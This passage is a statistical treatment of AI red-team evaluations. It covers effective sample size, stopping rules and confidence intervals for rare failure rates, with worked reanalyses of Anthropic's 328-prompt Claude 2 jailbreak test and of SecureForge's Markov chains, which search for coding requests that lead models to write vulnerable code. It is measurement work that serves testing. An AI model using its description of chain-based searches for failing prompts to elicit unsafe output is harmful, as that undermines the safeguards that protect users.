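With p categories, each step of the chain yields p verdicts. Let Λ be their covariance matrix at a single step. Its diagonal entries are θᵢ(1−θᵢ), and the others measure how far failures in different categories tend to occur on the same prompt. Let Σ be the corresponding matrix in the multivariate CLT, which also includes the covariances between steps. Vats and colleagues define the multivariate ESS as

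ESS = n (|Λ| / |Σ|)^(1/p),

where |·| is the determinant. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures how much space a cloud of points takes up in p dimensions, and the p-th root brings it back to the scale of a single variance. For p = 1 the formula reduces to n/τ.

To find how large this ESS must be, start with the joint 95% confidence region, an ellipsoid centred on the p estimates. Its volume is

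Vol = [2π^(p/2) / (pΓ(p/2))] · (χ²/n)^(p/2) · |Σ|^(1/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. (Vats and colleagues begin with a slightly larger value that allows for error in the estimate of Σ, and this approaches χ² in long runs.) They stop when the ellipsoid is small compared with the spread of the verdicts:

Vol^(1/p) ≤ ε |Λ|^(1/(2p)).

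Substituting the volume, squaring both sides and collecting n and the determinants on the left gives

ESS ≥ [2^(2/p) π / (pΓ(p/2))^(2/p)] · χ²/ε².

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the chain or the model being tested, so a tester can calculate this bound before the run starts. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 6,146 for one rate, 8,123 for three and 8,605 for five. It peaks at about 8,830 near p = 10, then declines towards 2πe/ε², or about 6,830, as p grows. The number of rates therefore makes little difference, but halving ε quadruples the bound.

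The bound can also be solved for the precision that a given ESS achieves. With five rates and an ESS of 10,000, ε is 0.0464. In an example from Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia, a slow chain of 50,000 steps had an estimated ESS of only 386, while even a loose ε of 0.10 requires 1,536 for one quantity.

### Why the default is too loose for rare failures

An ESS of 6,146 sounds large, and "5% precision" sounds strict. But the 5% refers to the full width of the interval as a fraction of λ. The half-width is

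(ε/2) √(θ(1−θ)),

and as a fraction of θ it is (ε/2) √((1−θ)/θ), which grows without limit as failures become rarer. At θ = 1% it is about 25% of the rate. At θ = 0.1% it is 79%, because 6,146 effective samples contain only about six failures on average.

If a tester wants the half-width to be a fraction r of the failure rate, setting 1.96 √(θ(1−θ)/ESS) equal to rθ gives

ESS ≈ 1.96² (1−θ) / (r²θ).

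| Failure rate θ | Half-width at ESS 6,146 (percentage points) | Half-width as a share of θ | ESS for ±50% of θ | ESS for ±10% of θ | Prompts for ±10% if τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 7.5% | 138 | 3,460 | 69,000 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 25% | 1,520 | 38,000 | 761,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.079 | 79% | 15,400 | 384,000 | 7.7 million |
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 250% | 154,000 | 3.84 million | 77 million |

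Flegal and Gong recommend ε = 0.02, which is much stricter and requires an ESS of about 38,400. The relative precision at a fixed ε depends on the failure rate, so this ESS is enough to estimate a failure rate of 1% to within ±10% of its value, but a rate of 0.1% only to within ±32%.

The tester doesn't know θ beforehand, so the table is for planning, and the tester uses the relative-magnitude rule during the run to decide when to stop. Estimating a rare failure rate to within ±10% of its value takes about 384 effective failures, whatever the rate. With τ = 20, that means about 7,700 failing prompts in the chain.

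These figures apply to a chain that targets the reference distribution. For a tilted chain, the variance also depends on the weights, but a tester could still use the relative-magnitude rule if they had a valid standard error for the reweighted rate.

### Stopping jointly or category by category

If a tester estimates five rates and runs until each has a narrow enough 90% interval, the chance that all five intervals contain the true rates may be well below 90%. The Bonferroni correction splits the permitted 10% error among the five, making each a 98% interval. Vats and colleagues compared the joint rule with separate intervals, both with and without this correction. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, aiming for 90% coverage of all the quantities together. The results for ε = 0.02 were as follows.

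| Example | Quantities | Joint rule: steps (coverage) | Separate, corrected: steps (coverage) | Separate, uncorrected: steps (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 844,000 (89.6%) | 1,262,000 (91.2%) | 630,000 (60.6%) |
| Autoregressive process | 5 | 87,700 (89.4%) | 1,071,000 (95.0%) | 533,000 (76.9%) |
| Lasso regression | 51 | 69,000 (89.2%) | 446,000 (90.5%) | 123,000 (0.9%) |

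The joint rule achieved close to the intended coverage with far fewer steps. Vats and colleagues argue that it does so by using the correlation between estimates, which separate intervals leave out. Its ellipsoid can follow the direction of the correlation, while a box made from separate intervals includes corners where the true values are very unlikely to be. The joint rule also needs no correction for the number of intervals, and sampling doesn't have to continue until the slowest quantity is precise enough on its own.

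The joint ESS can be much larger than the ESS of the slowest component. In the autoregressive example, each component equals a fixed fraction of its previous value plus random noise. The fraction was 0.9 for one component, 0.5 for another and 0.1 for the other three. After 100,000 steps, the joint ESS was about 55,000, while the individual figures were about 5,400 for the slowest component, 34,000 for the next and a little over 82,000 for the rest. With ε = 0.05, the joint rule stopped after 14,574 steps on average, when the slowest component had an ESS of only about 790. A rule for that component alone would have required an ESS of about 4,300 at the same confidence level.

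This trade may be sensible for someone estimating the average of a whole model's parameters. A tester might not want to make it for harm categories if the slow category were instructions for making weapons and the fast ones were rude language.

With the joint ESS, fast categories can make up for a slow one. If verdicts in different categories are uncorrelated, the joint ESS is the geometric mean of the separate ESSs. For example, if four categories have an ESS of 20,000 each and the fifth has 500, the joint ESS is about 9,560, which exceeds the minimum of 8,605 for five rates. But if the fifth category has a failure rate of 1%, its own 95% interval is still ±0.87 percentage points.

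The joint rule measures precision relative to the spread of the verdicts, so it has the same weakness for rare failures as the rule for a single rate. People also usually act on the categories one at a time. A developer deciding whether a model is too willing to help with dangerous requests needs a usable interval for that category, which a small five-dimensional ellipsoid doesn't guarantee.

Separate intervals require more steps, but the run in the autoregressive example was long mainly because of the slow component, not the correction. The correction roughly doubled the run, from 533,000 steps to 1,071,000. For ten categories at 95% confidence, it would also roughly double the required ESS. The rest of the delay reflects a real shortage of information about the slow component.

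Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia describe a compromise that gives each quantity its own interval but uses the estimated correlations to choose the smallest common multiplier for which all the intervals contain their true values at once with the stated probability. These intervals are typically narrower than Bonferroni's when the estimates are correlated. A tester could set a tolerance for each category, based on how serious and how rare its failures are, and stop when every interval is within its tolerance.

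Joint rules are also hard to use with many categories, because the estimate of Σ needs more batches than there are rates, and preferably many more. For a weather model with 185 quantities, Vats and colleagues used a minimum run of 50,000 steps, which their batch length divided into about 224 batches. The estimated joint ESS was 55,170, more than the number of steps. With so few batches per quantity, the determinant of the estimated Σ tends to be much too small, and a rough calculation suggests that this alone would nearly double the estimated ESS. A simpler mistake is to include a total alongside the mutually exclusive categories that add up to it, which makes both determinants zero and the joint ESS undefined.

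### Runs with no failures

If every verdict in a run is a pass, then θ̂, λ̂ and σ̂ are all zero. Under the absolute rule, the interval has zero width, so the run stops as soon as the minimum run length and the 1/n term allow. The tester would then report a failure rate of 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Under the two relative rules, the tolerance is also zero, and the 1/n term keeps the run going until a failure appears. Software that omits this term would compare zero with zero and could stop immediately. The ESS becomes zero divided by zero, as does the joint ESS if even one category has no failures.

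The problem remains after the first failure. With one failure in n prompts, batch means gives σ̂² = 1/n, the same as the estimated variance of a single verdict. The estimated τ is therefore exactly 1 and the estimated ESS is n, however correlated the chain is. If this happens at 10,000 prompts, the tester can stop under the relative-standard-deviation rule with ε = 0.05, with an estimate of 0.01% and an interval that extends below zero. Under the relative-magnitude rule, the tester continues sampling because the half-width is nearly twice the estimate.

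If n independent draws all pass, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper 95% bound on the failure rate θ. The probability of n passes in a row is (1−θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 independent passes and no failures.

In a correlated chain, n passes are weaker evidence. For the two-state chain, the probability of seeing no failure is (1−θ)(1−a)ⁿ⁻¹, where a is the chance of moving from a pass to a failure. Setting this to 0.05 gives a ≈ 3/n, and since a ≈ θb for rare failures, the bound becomes

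θ ≲ 3/(nb),

or three times the average length of a run of failures, divided by n. If failures last ten prompts on average, ruling out 0.1% takes about 30,000 consecutive passes. Replacing n by the ESS in the rule of three would give about 57,000. That is more cautious than necessary here, because τ also reflects variation in how long runs of failures last, which has no effect on whether the chain meets one at all.

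Either version requires a value for b or τ, which the tester can't estimate from a run of passes because it contains no information about how long failures last. The value has to come from another source, such as an earlier run that found failures or a chain started from a known failing prompt. If failures last 100 prompts instead of ten, the required number of passes rises from 30,000 to 300,000. When the tester can sample the reference distribution directly, 2,995 fresh prompts with one response each give the same bound without any assumption about b.

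## Anthropic's 328-prompt test: related prompts and repeated responses

Verdicts can be correlated even when no Markov chain produced the prompts. In July 2023 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude 2 model and published the result of a test on 328 harmful prompts. The prompts included common jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*. Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. In four of the 328 cases, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reanalysed the result and found that, if the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts that lead to a response scored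 this way runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

The figure 4/328, or 1.2%, is the share of prompts that were flagged, not the chance that a harmful prompt gets a harmful response. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The only clue in Anthropic's model card is that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the responses sampled for that prompt.

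If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Under that rule, the share of flagged prompts is an ASR@5 and would tend to rise if Anthropic drew more responses per prompt.

Comparisons between models also depend on the unit. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), describes the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming evaluation, without specifying the unit. Suppose an old model fails half the time on each of its bad prompts, and a new one fails a quarter of the time on the same prompts. The rate of harmful responses halves, but the chance of seeing at least one harmful response in five tries at a bad prompt falls only from 97% to 76%.

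### Groups of related prompts

The interval from 0.33% to 3.09% is too narrow if the prompts resemble each other. Kaur notes that benchmark authors usually build prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, and a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect.

Suppose that n verdicts fall into groups of m, that any two verdicts in the same group have correlation ρ, and that different groups are independent. The sum of one group's verdicts has m variances of θ(1−θ) and m(m−1) covariances of ρθ(1−θ), which add up to mθ(1−θ)[1 + (m−1)ρ]. Adding the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives

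Var(θ̂) = [θ(1−θ)/n] · [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect, and the ESS is n divided by it. In Kaur's examples, groups of 10 with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 have one of 3.4, for an ESS of about 29% of n. If Anthropic's 328 prompts came in groups of about ten with ρ = 0.1, their ESS was about 173. Outsiders generally can't check these assumptions. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from model developers, and none reported how the verdicts depended on each other.

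The five responses to each prompt also form a group. If each prompt either always produces a failure or never does, ρ is 1, the design effect is 5, and the 1,640 responses have an effective sample size of 328. If all prompts have the same failure rate, ρ is 0 and the effective sample size is 1,640.

Every pair of verdicts in a group is equally correlated, so the design effect keeps growing with the group size m. With ρ = 0.1, a group of 100 has a design effect of 10.9. In a chain, correlation usually fades with distance. If neighbouring verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, and each further step divides it by ten, the autocorrelation time is 1.22 however long the chain runs. Doubling the length of a chain therefore doubles the ESS, but doubling the size of each group may add very little. With 328 independent prompts and ρ = 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the ESS can never exceed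 328/0.5 = 656, however many responses each prompt gets. However, a tester who knows where each group begins and ends can treat the group averages as independent observations, without choosing a batch length.

Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, because an expert who bases each of a hundred probes on the previous one has not run a hundred independent trials. This is sensible for a person whose strategy changes as they learn. But counting a whole run of a Markov chain with a fixed rule as one trial would discard most of the information, because the influence of earlier states on later ones gradually fades.

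### Several responses at each step of a chain

A prompt chain with repeated responses has both kinds of correlation. Suppose the chain visits prompts x₁, …, xₙ and the tester draws m independent responses to each. Let Ȳᵢ be the share of responses at step i that are failures. Then Ȳᵢ = θ(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where θ(xᵢ) is the prompt's failure rate and eᵢ is the sampling error from drawing only m responses.

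1. Let B be the variance of θ(x) between prompts. The average of θ(x₁), …, θ(xₙ) has variance of about τB/n in a long run, where τ is now the autocorrelation time of these failure probabilities, which can differ from that of the verdicts.
2. A single response to prompt x has variance θ(x)(1−θ(x)). Let W be the average of this over prompts. The mean of m responses then has an error variance of W/m, and averaging over n steps reduces it to W/(mn).
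3. The errors have mean zero whatever prompts the chain visits, so they are uncorrelated with the failure probabilities and the two variances add:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [τB + W/m]/n.

B and W sum to θ(1−θ), and B/(B+W) is the correlation ρ between two responses to the same prompt. With independent prompts, τ = 1 and the formula reduces to the design effect. With one response per prompt, the verdicts have an autocorrelation time of 1 + (τ−1)ρ, so randomness in the responses weakens the effect of correlation between prompts.

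The derivation assumes that the recorded responses don't influence where the chain goes, so it doesn't apply to samplers such as SecureForge, which use repeated responses to decide whether to accept a move. It also assumes that the tester draws fresh responses when the chain rejects a move and stays at the same prompt, because reusing the old ones would repeat their errors.

Suppose 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Then θ = 1%, B = 0.0049 and W = 0.0050. With 328 independent prompts, going from one response per prompt to five reduces the 95% half-width from 1.08 to 0.83 percentage points. With 10,000 steps of a chain whose τ is 20, the same change reduces it only from 0.63 to 0.62, because nearly all the variance comes from the chain's slow movement between prompts.

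### How many responses to draw per prompt

Let c_prompt be the cost of one chain step, including writing and scoring the proposed prompt, and c_response the cost of drawing and judging one response. A budget C pays for n = C/(c_prompt + m·c_response) steps, so the variance is

(τB + W/m)(c_prompt + m·c_response)/C.

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms in the numerator depend on m. These are mτB·c_response, which grows with m, and W·c_prompt/m, which shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

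m = √( W·c_prompt / (τB·c_response) ).

The best number of responses is proportional to 1/√τ because slow mixing enlarges the B term, which only more steps can reduce. Extra responses reduce only the W term. The table gives the optimum when a chain step takes ten times as much compute as a response. Both sets of prompts have an overall failure rate of 1%.

| Autocorrelation time τ of θ(x) | Best m if 2% of prompts fail half the time | Best m if prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 2% |
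|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 54 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 5.4 |

If the first set of prompts were independent, five responses per prompt would be close to optimal. With τ = 20, five responses per prompt would cost about 31% more than one for the same precision. Where the formula gives less than 1, the tester should draw one response per prompt and might save money by judging only every second or third prompt.

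This applies only if the tester just wants the average. With one response per prompt, the tester can't distinguish a prompt that always fails from one that fails occasionally, or estimate an ASR@N. To plan a run, the tester also needs rough values of B and W, which require a pilot run with at least two responses to each prompt. The tester can estimate the standard error without B or W by applying batch means to the step averages Ȳᵢ, which include both sources of variation.

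### Intervals when failures are few

All of these variances are usually turned into an interval by assuming that θ̂ is approximately normal, which is doubtful when a test has produced only four failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated evaluations with independent questions. They drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Two alternatives did well even in smaller datasets:

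- The Wilson interval contains every value of θ that satisfies |θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1−θ)/n). Its standard error comes from the candidate θ instead of the estimate, so it doesn't shrink to zero when there are no failures.
- The beta interval takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1+k, 1+n−k) distribution, where k is the number of failures. This is the Bayesian answer for someone who initially considers all rates equally likely.

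The set-up favours the beta interval, since drawing the true rates from the distribution that the interval assumes guarantees the right coverage on average. Only about 1% of the simulated rates were below 1%, so the simulations also say little about rare failures. The binomial distribution gives the coverage for a test of Anthropic's size directly:

| Method | 95% interval for 4 failures in 328 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% |
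|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03% to 2.41% | 84% |
| Wilson | 0.48% to 3.09% | 95% |
| Beta | 0.50% to 3.08% | 95% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.33% to 3.09% | 98% |

Nearly all of the normal interval's misses lie below the true rate.

These figures assume independent prompts. One way to adjust for correlated prompts is to keep θ̂ and replace n with the ESS. For the Claude 2 result, an ESS of 173 would widen the Wilson interval to between 0.34% and 4.2%. Kaur warns against making this substitution in the exact interval, which is defined only for whole numbers of independent trials, and recommends using the exact interval on the original counts together with an interval that models the dependence. The beta-binomial model is one option for the second interval. It gives each group of prompts its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

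The substitution can also err on the side of caution by understating how much evidence a test with no failures provides. With 520 prompts in groups of ten, ρ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.5% if the prompts were independent. Under the beta-binomial model it is 2.6%, while putting the ESS of 274 into the binomial formula gives 6.4%.

For a chain, the Wilson repair works well if the tester knows τ. In the two-state chain with a failure rate of 1% and failures that last ten steps on average, an approximate calculation for 10,000 steps gives the Wilson interval about 95% coverage and the normal interval about 91%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, Wilson coverage is about 94%, but the normal interval's coverage falls to about 60%, mostly because so many runs contain no failures.

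Testers normally have to estimate τ from the same few failures, though. Call each unbroken run of failures a streak, and let L be its length. If failures are rare and each streak falls in a separate batch, batch means gives an effective number of failures of

ESS × θ̂ ≈ (ΣL)²/ΣL²,

which never exceeds the number of streaks. That is sensible, but the estimate of τ still tends to be too low. With a single streak it equals the streak's length, which averages 10 in this example, while the true τ is 19. Long streaks contribute most to τ, and a short run will probably not include one.

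At a failure rate of 0.1%, a rough calculation suggests that the Wilson interval with an estimated ESS contains the true rate in about 85% of the runs that have any failures. It lies entirely below the true rate in about 6% of those runs, compared with 17% for the normal interval. Wilson is therefore the better choice, but calling it a 95% interval would overstate its coverage. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with grouped questions, where even normal intervals adjusted for the grouping had poor coverage in small datasets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every dataset size.

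The beta interval also works poorly when the effective count is small, because its uniform prior adds one failure. This matters a great deal if the data contain only half an effective failure. A tester with fewer than about ten streaks would probably do better to take τ from an earlier run with many failures, or use the largest plausible value, and report the number of streaks with the interval.

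## SecureForge: chains of rephrased coding requests

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford released SecureForge, a procedure for making language models write safer code. One part of it is a chain of prompts, which uses repeated responses to choose the next prompt. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, turns 25 common software weaknesses into realistic Python coding requests and removes any mention of the weakness.
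2. The tested model writes programs for each request, and Semgrep, a static analyser (software that inspects code without running it), checks them for flaws.
3. The researchers keep requests that led to insecure code, 20 for each weakness. They set aside half of these 500 for evaluation and use the other 250 as seeds.
4. A Markov chain starts from each seed. GPT-5.4 rewrites the current request as a slightly different task, and the tested model writes several programs for it. The chance of accepting the new request depends on how often its programs are flawed, relative to the current request's.
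5. A search procedure uses the collected requests to improve the tested model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

Each chain discards three burn-in steps and keeps 32. With 250 seeds, this gives 8,000 requests per tested model, or 80,000 across the ten models. The corpus has exactly one entry per kept step, so it presumably repeats a request wherever a chain rejected a move. Each model has its own failure rates and therefore its own target distribution, so only 8,000 of the 80,000 entries are relevant to any one model's rate.

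The sampler represents its uncertainty about each request's failure rate with a beta distribution, and draws programs until the variance of that distribution falls below 0.015, a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Starting from a uniform prior, this takes six programs if they all get the same verdict and 14 if the verdicts split evenly. That's enough to distinguish a 90% failure rate from a 10% one, but not 5% from 1%.

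The chains were used to build a large, varied corpus for step 5, and they seem to have done this well. The team found that the chains were up to twice as successful at finding new vulnerable requests as rephrasing without the accept-or-reject step. The published vulnerability rates come from the 250 held-out requests. Among programs that passed their functional tests, an average of 20.1% were vulnerable when the instructions listed the security issues to avoid, and 11.8% with SecureForge's system prompt. The held-out requests had also been through the selection in step 3, so these figures are better for comparing instructions than for estimating how often users get insecure code.

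### Why the chain's average is too high

A tester might still want to use the 8,000 chain entries to estimate a model's failure rate. The chain's target is

π(x) ∝ p_fail(x) · p_user(x),

where p_fail(x) is the request's failure rate θ(x), and p_user is the reference distribution D. These products add up to θ, the overall failure rate, so π(x) = D(x)θ(x)/θ. The average failure rate along a long chain is then

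E_π[θ(x)] = Σ D(x)θ(x)²/θ = E[θ(x)²] / E[θ(x)],

where the expectations on the right are over D. This is the probability that a second response to a request fails, given that the first one did. It also equals θ plus the variance of θ(x) divided by θ, so it is too high unless every request has the same failure rate.

Suppose 90% of users' requests fail 1% of the time, and the other 10% fail half the time. Users experience a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. The average of θ(x)² is 0.02509, so the chain's average failure rate is 0.02509/0.059, or about 42.5%.

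### Undoing the tilt

Since the chain gives each request a weight proportional to θ(x), dividing by θ(x) should cancel the tilt. The average of 1/θ(x) along the chain is

E_π[1/θ(x)] = Σ [D(x)θ(x)/θ] · [1/θ(x)] = 1/θ,

provided that every request can fail. The reciprocal of this average, the harmonic mean of the failure rates along the chain, therefore estimates θ. In the example, the chain spends about 15% of its time on the requests that fail 1% of the time and 85% on the others. The average of 1/θ(x) is 0.1525 × 100 + 0.8475 × 2 = 16.95, and 1/16.95 is 5.9%.

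The correction depends heavily on requests that the chain rarely visits. If the safer 90% of requests fail 0.01% of the time instead, θ is 5.0%, but the chain spends only 0.18% of its steps on those requests. Even with independent draws from π, about 94% of 32-step runs would miss them and give an estimate of 50%. If a run included one, the estimate would be about 0.3%. The variance of 1/θ(x) along the chain is finite only if the average of 1/θ(x) over D is finite. If failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is infinite and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply.

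The harmonic mean also leaves out requests that never fail, because the chain gives them no weight, so it estimates the failure rate only among requests that can fail. If half of all requests never fail and the rest are as in the first example, the true rate falls to 2.95%, but the chain doesn't change and the harmonic mean is still 5.9%.

In practice, the tester also has to estimate θ(x). Reusing the responses that decided whether to accept a request biases the estimate upward, because the chain favours requests whose responses happened to fail. Suppose the sampler draws six programs for each proposed request and accepts in proportion to the observed share of failures. It never moves to a request with no observed failures, so every recorded share, and therefore their harmonic mean, is at least 1/6 (about 17%), whatever the true rate. In the example, the harmonic mean would settle at about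 39%.

The tester can estimate 1/θ(x) without bias by drawing fresh responses at each step until one fails and counting them, because the expected count is exactly 1/θ(x). But this takes 1/θ responses per step on average, as many as it takes to find one failure by sampling users' requests directly. In the first example, the variance of the counts along the chain is also about ten times as large as with direct sampling, so the chain would need about ten times as many responses for the same precision, even if its steps were independent.

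The SecureForge toolkit, the software that the team released, has a feature that could help. It runs two chains from each seed, one seeking requests that produce vulnerable code and the other seeking requests that produce safe code. If the safe-code chain weights each request by 1 − θ(x), the two chains can be combined without dividing by small numbers. Let G be the average failure rate along the safe-code chain and H the average pass rate along the failure chain. Then

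G = E[θ(x)(1−θ(x))]/(1−θ) and H = E[θ(x)(1−θ(x))]/θ,

so (1−θ)G = θH and θ = G/(G+H). This is the balance condition of the two-state chain, with G as the chance of moving from a pass to a failure and H as the chance of moving back. In the example, G is 3.6% and H is 57.5%, which gives 5.9%. The safe-code chain also covers requests that never fail. However, G is never larger than θ, so failures in this chain are at least as rare as among users' requests, and direct sampling is still the cheaper option.

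### Does the chain sample its stated target?

All these corrections assume that the chain samples π. D drops out of SecureForge's acceptance ratio only because the team assumes that all fluent requests are equally likely, which is not true of real requests. The team also examined 203 coding tasks from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the changed files contained at least one new security finding afterwards. If the tasks are independent, the 95% Wilson interval is 7% to 16%. The 11% figure is much closer to a failure rate for users than any estimate the chains can provide, although it describes the agents those developers used.

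The acceptance ratio should also include the proposal probabilities q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x). SecureForge compares only the failure rates, which is correct if GPT-5.4 is as likely to turn request A into request B as B into A. Suppose A and B fail equally often, but GPT-5.4 turns A into B 90% of the time and B into A 10% of the time. The chain then accepts every proposal and spends 90% of its time at B, although its stated target gives A and B equal weight.

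More generally, suppose that repeated rephrasing without an accept-or-reject step forms a reversible chain that converges to a distribution μ. Adding SecureForge's acceptance rule then gives a chain with target μ(x)θ(x), so μ, which depends on the rephraser, replaces the user distribution. If the rephrasing is not reversible, the distribution the chain samples generally has no simple formula.

Some evidence suggests that language models are not symmetric rephrasers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. At first, as measured by perplexity, the original text was much harder to predict from its paraphrase than the paraphrase was from the original. After several rounds the two directions became about equally predictable, but by then the paraphrases had lost much of their diversity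 and tended to alternate between two similar forms. For GPT-4o, the average similarity between a paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier was 0.81, where 1 means identical. Changing the instructions at random or alternating between models did not break the cycle.

SecureForge's chains probably wander more than this, because Wang and colleagues always continued from the most probable of ten candidates, whereas SecureForge's instructions are to write a meaningfully different task. But the new task must also use the same libraries and skills, which should keep each chain near its seed.

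A tester could correct for the asymmetry by using a rephraser whose token probabilities are available and computing q in both directions. The correction can be large because small per-token differences compound over a request. If the reverse rewrite is less likely by an average factor of e^0.1 (about 10%) per token, the ratio of reverse to forward probability over 60 tokens is e⁻⁶, or about 1/400. The corrected sampler might then reject many proposals that SecureForge accepts.

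### Failing seeds and a short burn-in

Starting from requests known to fail can be an advantage rather than a source of bias. Suppose a tester draws requests from D, gets one response to each, and keeps the request if that response fails. The tester keeps request x with probability θ(x), so the kept requests are independent draws from π and need no burn-in. The share of requests kept also estimates θ directly. A pipeline like SecureForge's could therefore yield a failure rate before any chain starts, if the researchers recorded how many candidate requests they discarded. This rate would apply to requests written by GPT-5.4, not by users.

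SecureForge's seeds don't meet these conditions. The quota of 20 requests per weakness gives all 25 weaknesses equal shares, regardless of how common they are among users or how often they lead to failures. A single long chain that mixed well would eventually correct those shares, but a chain of 35 small rewrites will probably stay close to its original topic. Pooling the chains then gives an average over neighbourhoods that the researchers chose. To get a rate for users, a tester would need to estimate the failure rate in every neighbourhood, including those where no seed failed, and weight each rate by the neighbourhood's share of real requests.

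Three burn-in steps are also very few. If a chain accepts half of its proposals, it has a one-in-eight chance of still being at its seed when the burn-in ends. If the seed's influence shrinks by 10% per step (an autocorrelation time of 19), about 20% of the initial bias would remain in the average over the next 32 steps. With seeds whose failure rates are on average 30 percentage points above the target average, the chain averages would then be about 6 points too high.

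Running many chains does not reduce this bias, because all of them share it. If failure rates along each chain have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 250 independent chains has a standard error of only about 1.2 points, so a 95% interval would almost certainly not contain the target average. Discarding 30 steps instead of three would cut the remaining bias to about 0.3 points but would also lengthen each chain from 35 steps to 62. A tester who knows the bias is small might prefer to use the extra steps on new seeds.

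### When a noisy acceptance ratio is exact

The sampler has to decide whether to move using estimates of θ(x) from perhaps six to fourteen programs. This noise need not change the target. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, study a method that remains exact under three conditions:

- The estimate is never negative, and its expected value at every prompt is θ(x), or the same constant multiple of it.
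- The sampler makes a fresh estimate for each proposed prompt.
- It keeps the current prompt's estimate until the chain moves, instead of making a new one at every step.

The proof treats the prompt and its estimate together as the state of the chain. Let Q_x(t) be the probability that the estimate at prompt x comes out as t, and let the target for the pair be proportional to D(x)Q_x(t)t. The sampler proposes a new pair (x′, t′) with probability q(x′ | x)Q_x′(t′). In the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, the Q terms cancel and leave

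D(x′) t′ q(x | x′) / [ D(x) t q(x′ | x) ],

which is the usual ratio with estimates in place of the true failure rates. Adding up the target over all values of t gives D(x) times the expected estimate, which is D(x)θ(x), as required.

The estimates can be extremely crude. If D is uniform, the rephraser is symmetric and the chain starts with a failing response, a sampler could draw one response to each proposed request, move if that response fails, and stay put if it passes. This chain has exactly the right target without determining any request's failure rate.

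SecureForge's procedure may not satisfy the conditions, because its stopping rule makes the number of programs depend on their verdicts. With a uniform prior, sampling ends after six passes in a row, but one failure among the first six extends it to at least eight programs. For a request with a small failure rate θ(x), the chance of one failure in the first six is about 6θ(x), and the observed share of failures is then usually 1/8. The expected share is therefore about 0.75 θ(x), while for a request that fails half the time it is exactly 0.5. The rule gives rarely failing requests about a quarter too little weight. Using only the first six verdicts in the acceptance ratio would fix this, since the sampler always draws at least six programs.

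Using the mean of the beta distribution instead of the observed share would cause a larger error. After six passes and no failures, this mean is 1/8, so a request that never fails would still get positive weight. With six programs per request in the earlier example, the chain's average failure rate would be about 15% instead of 42.5%. Dividing by θ(x) would then be the wrong correction, because the chain would not sample requests in proportion to θ(x).

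The result also changes if the sampler re-estimates the current prompt at every step. Andrieu and Roberts note that this version typically has the wrong stationary distribution, although the error should shrink as the estimates improve. *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings* (Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts, 2015) shows that it can have no stationary distribution. This can't happen with a finite set of prompts if the chain can move between all of them, but the bias can still be severe. For example, suppose one request fails half the time, another fails 1% of the time, and the sampler draws one fresh response to each at every step. If the software accepts the move when both responses pass, the chain spends only about twice as long at the first request as at the second, when it should spend 50 times as long.

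Keeping the old estimate can also make the chain stick. If a request fails 1% of the time but one of its six programs happens to be flawed, its recorded share is 1/6, about 17 times the true rate. The chain then tends to reject moves to other rarely failing requests until one of them also gets an estimate that is far too high. *Pseudo-Marginal Slice Sampling* (2015) describes this "sticking" as notorious. *Convergence properties of pseudo-marginal Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2012) shows that the noisy chain has a spectral gap, meaning it converges exponentially fast in a certain sense, if the chain with exact failure rates has one and the ratio of estimate to true value has an upper limit. Here the observed share can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/θ(x). This limit rises as failures become rarer and is enormous for requests that almost never fail.

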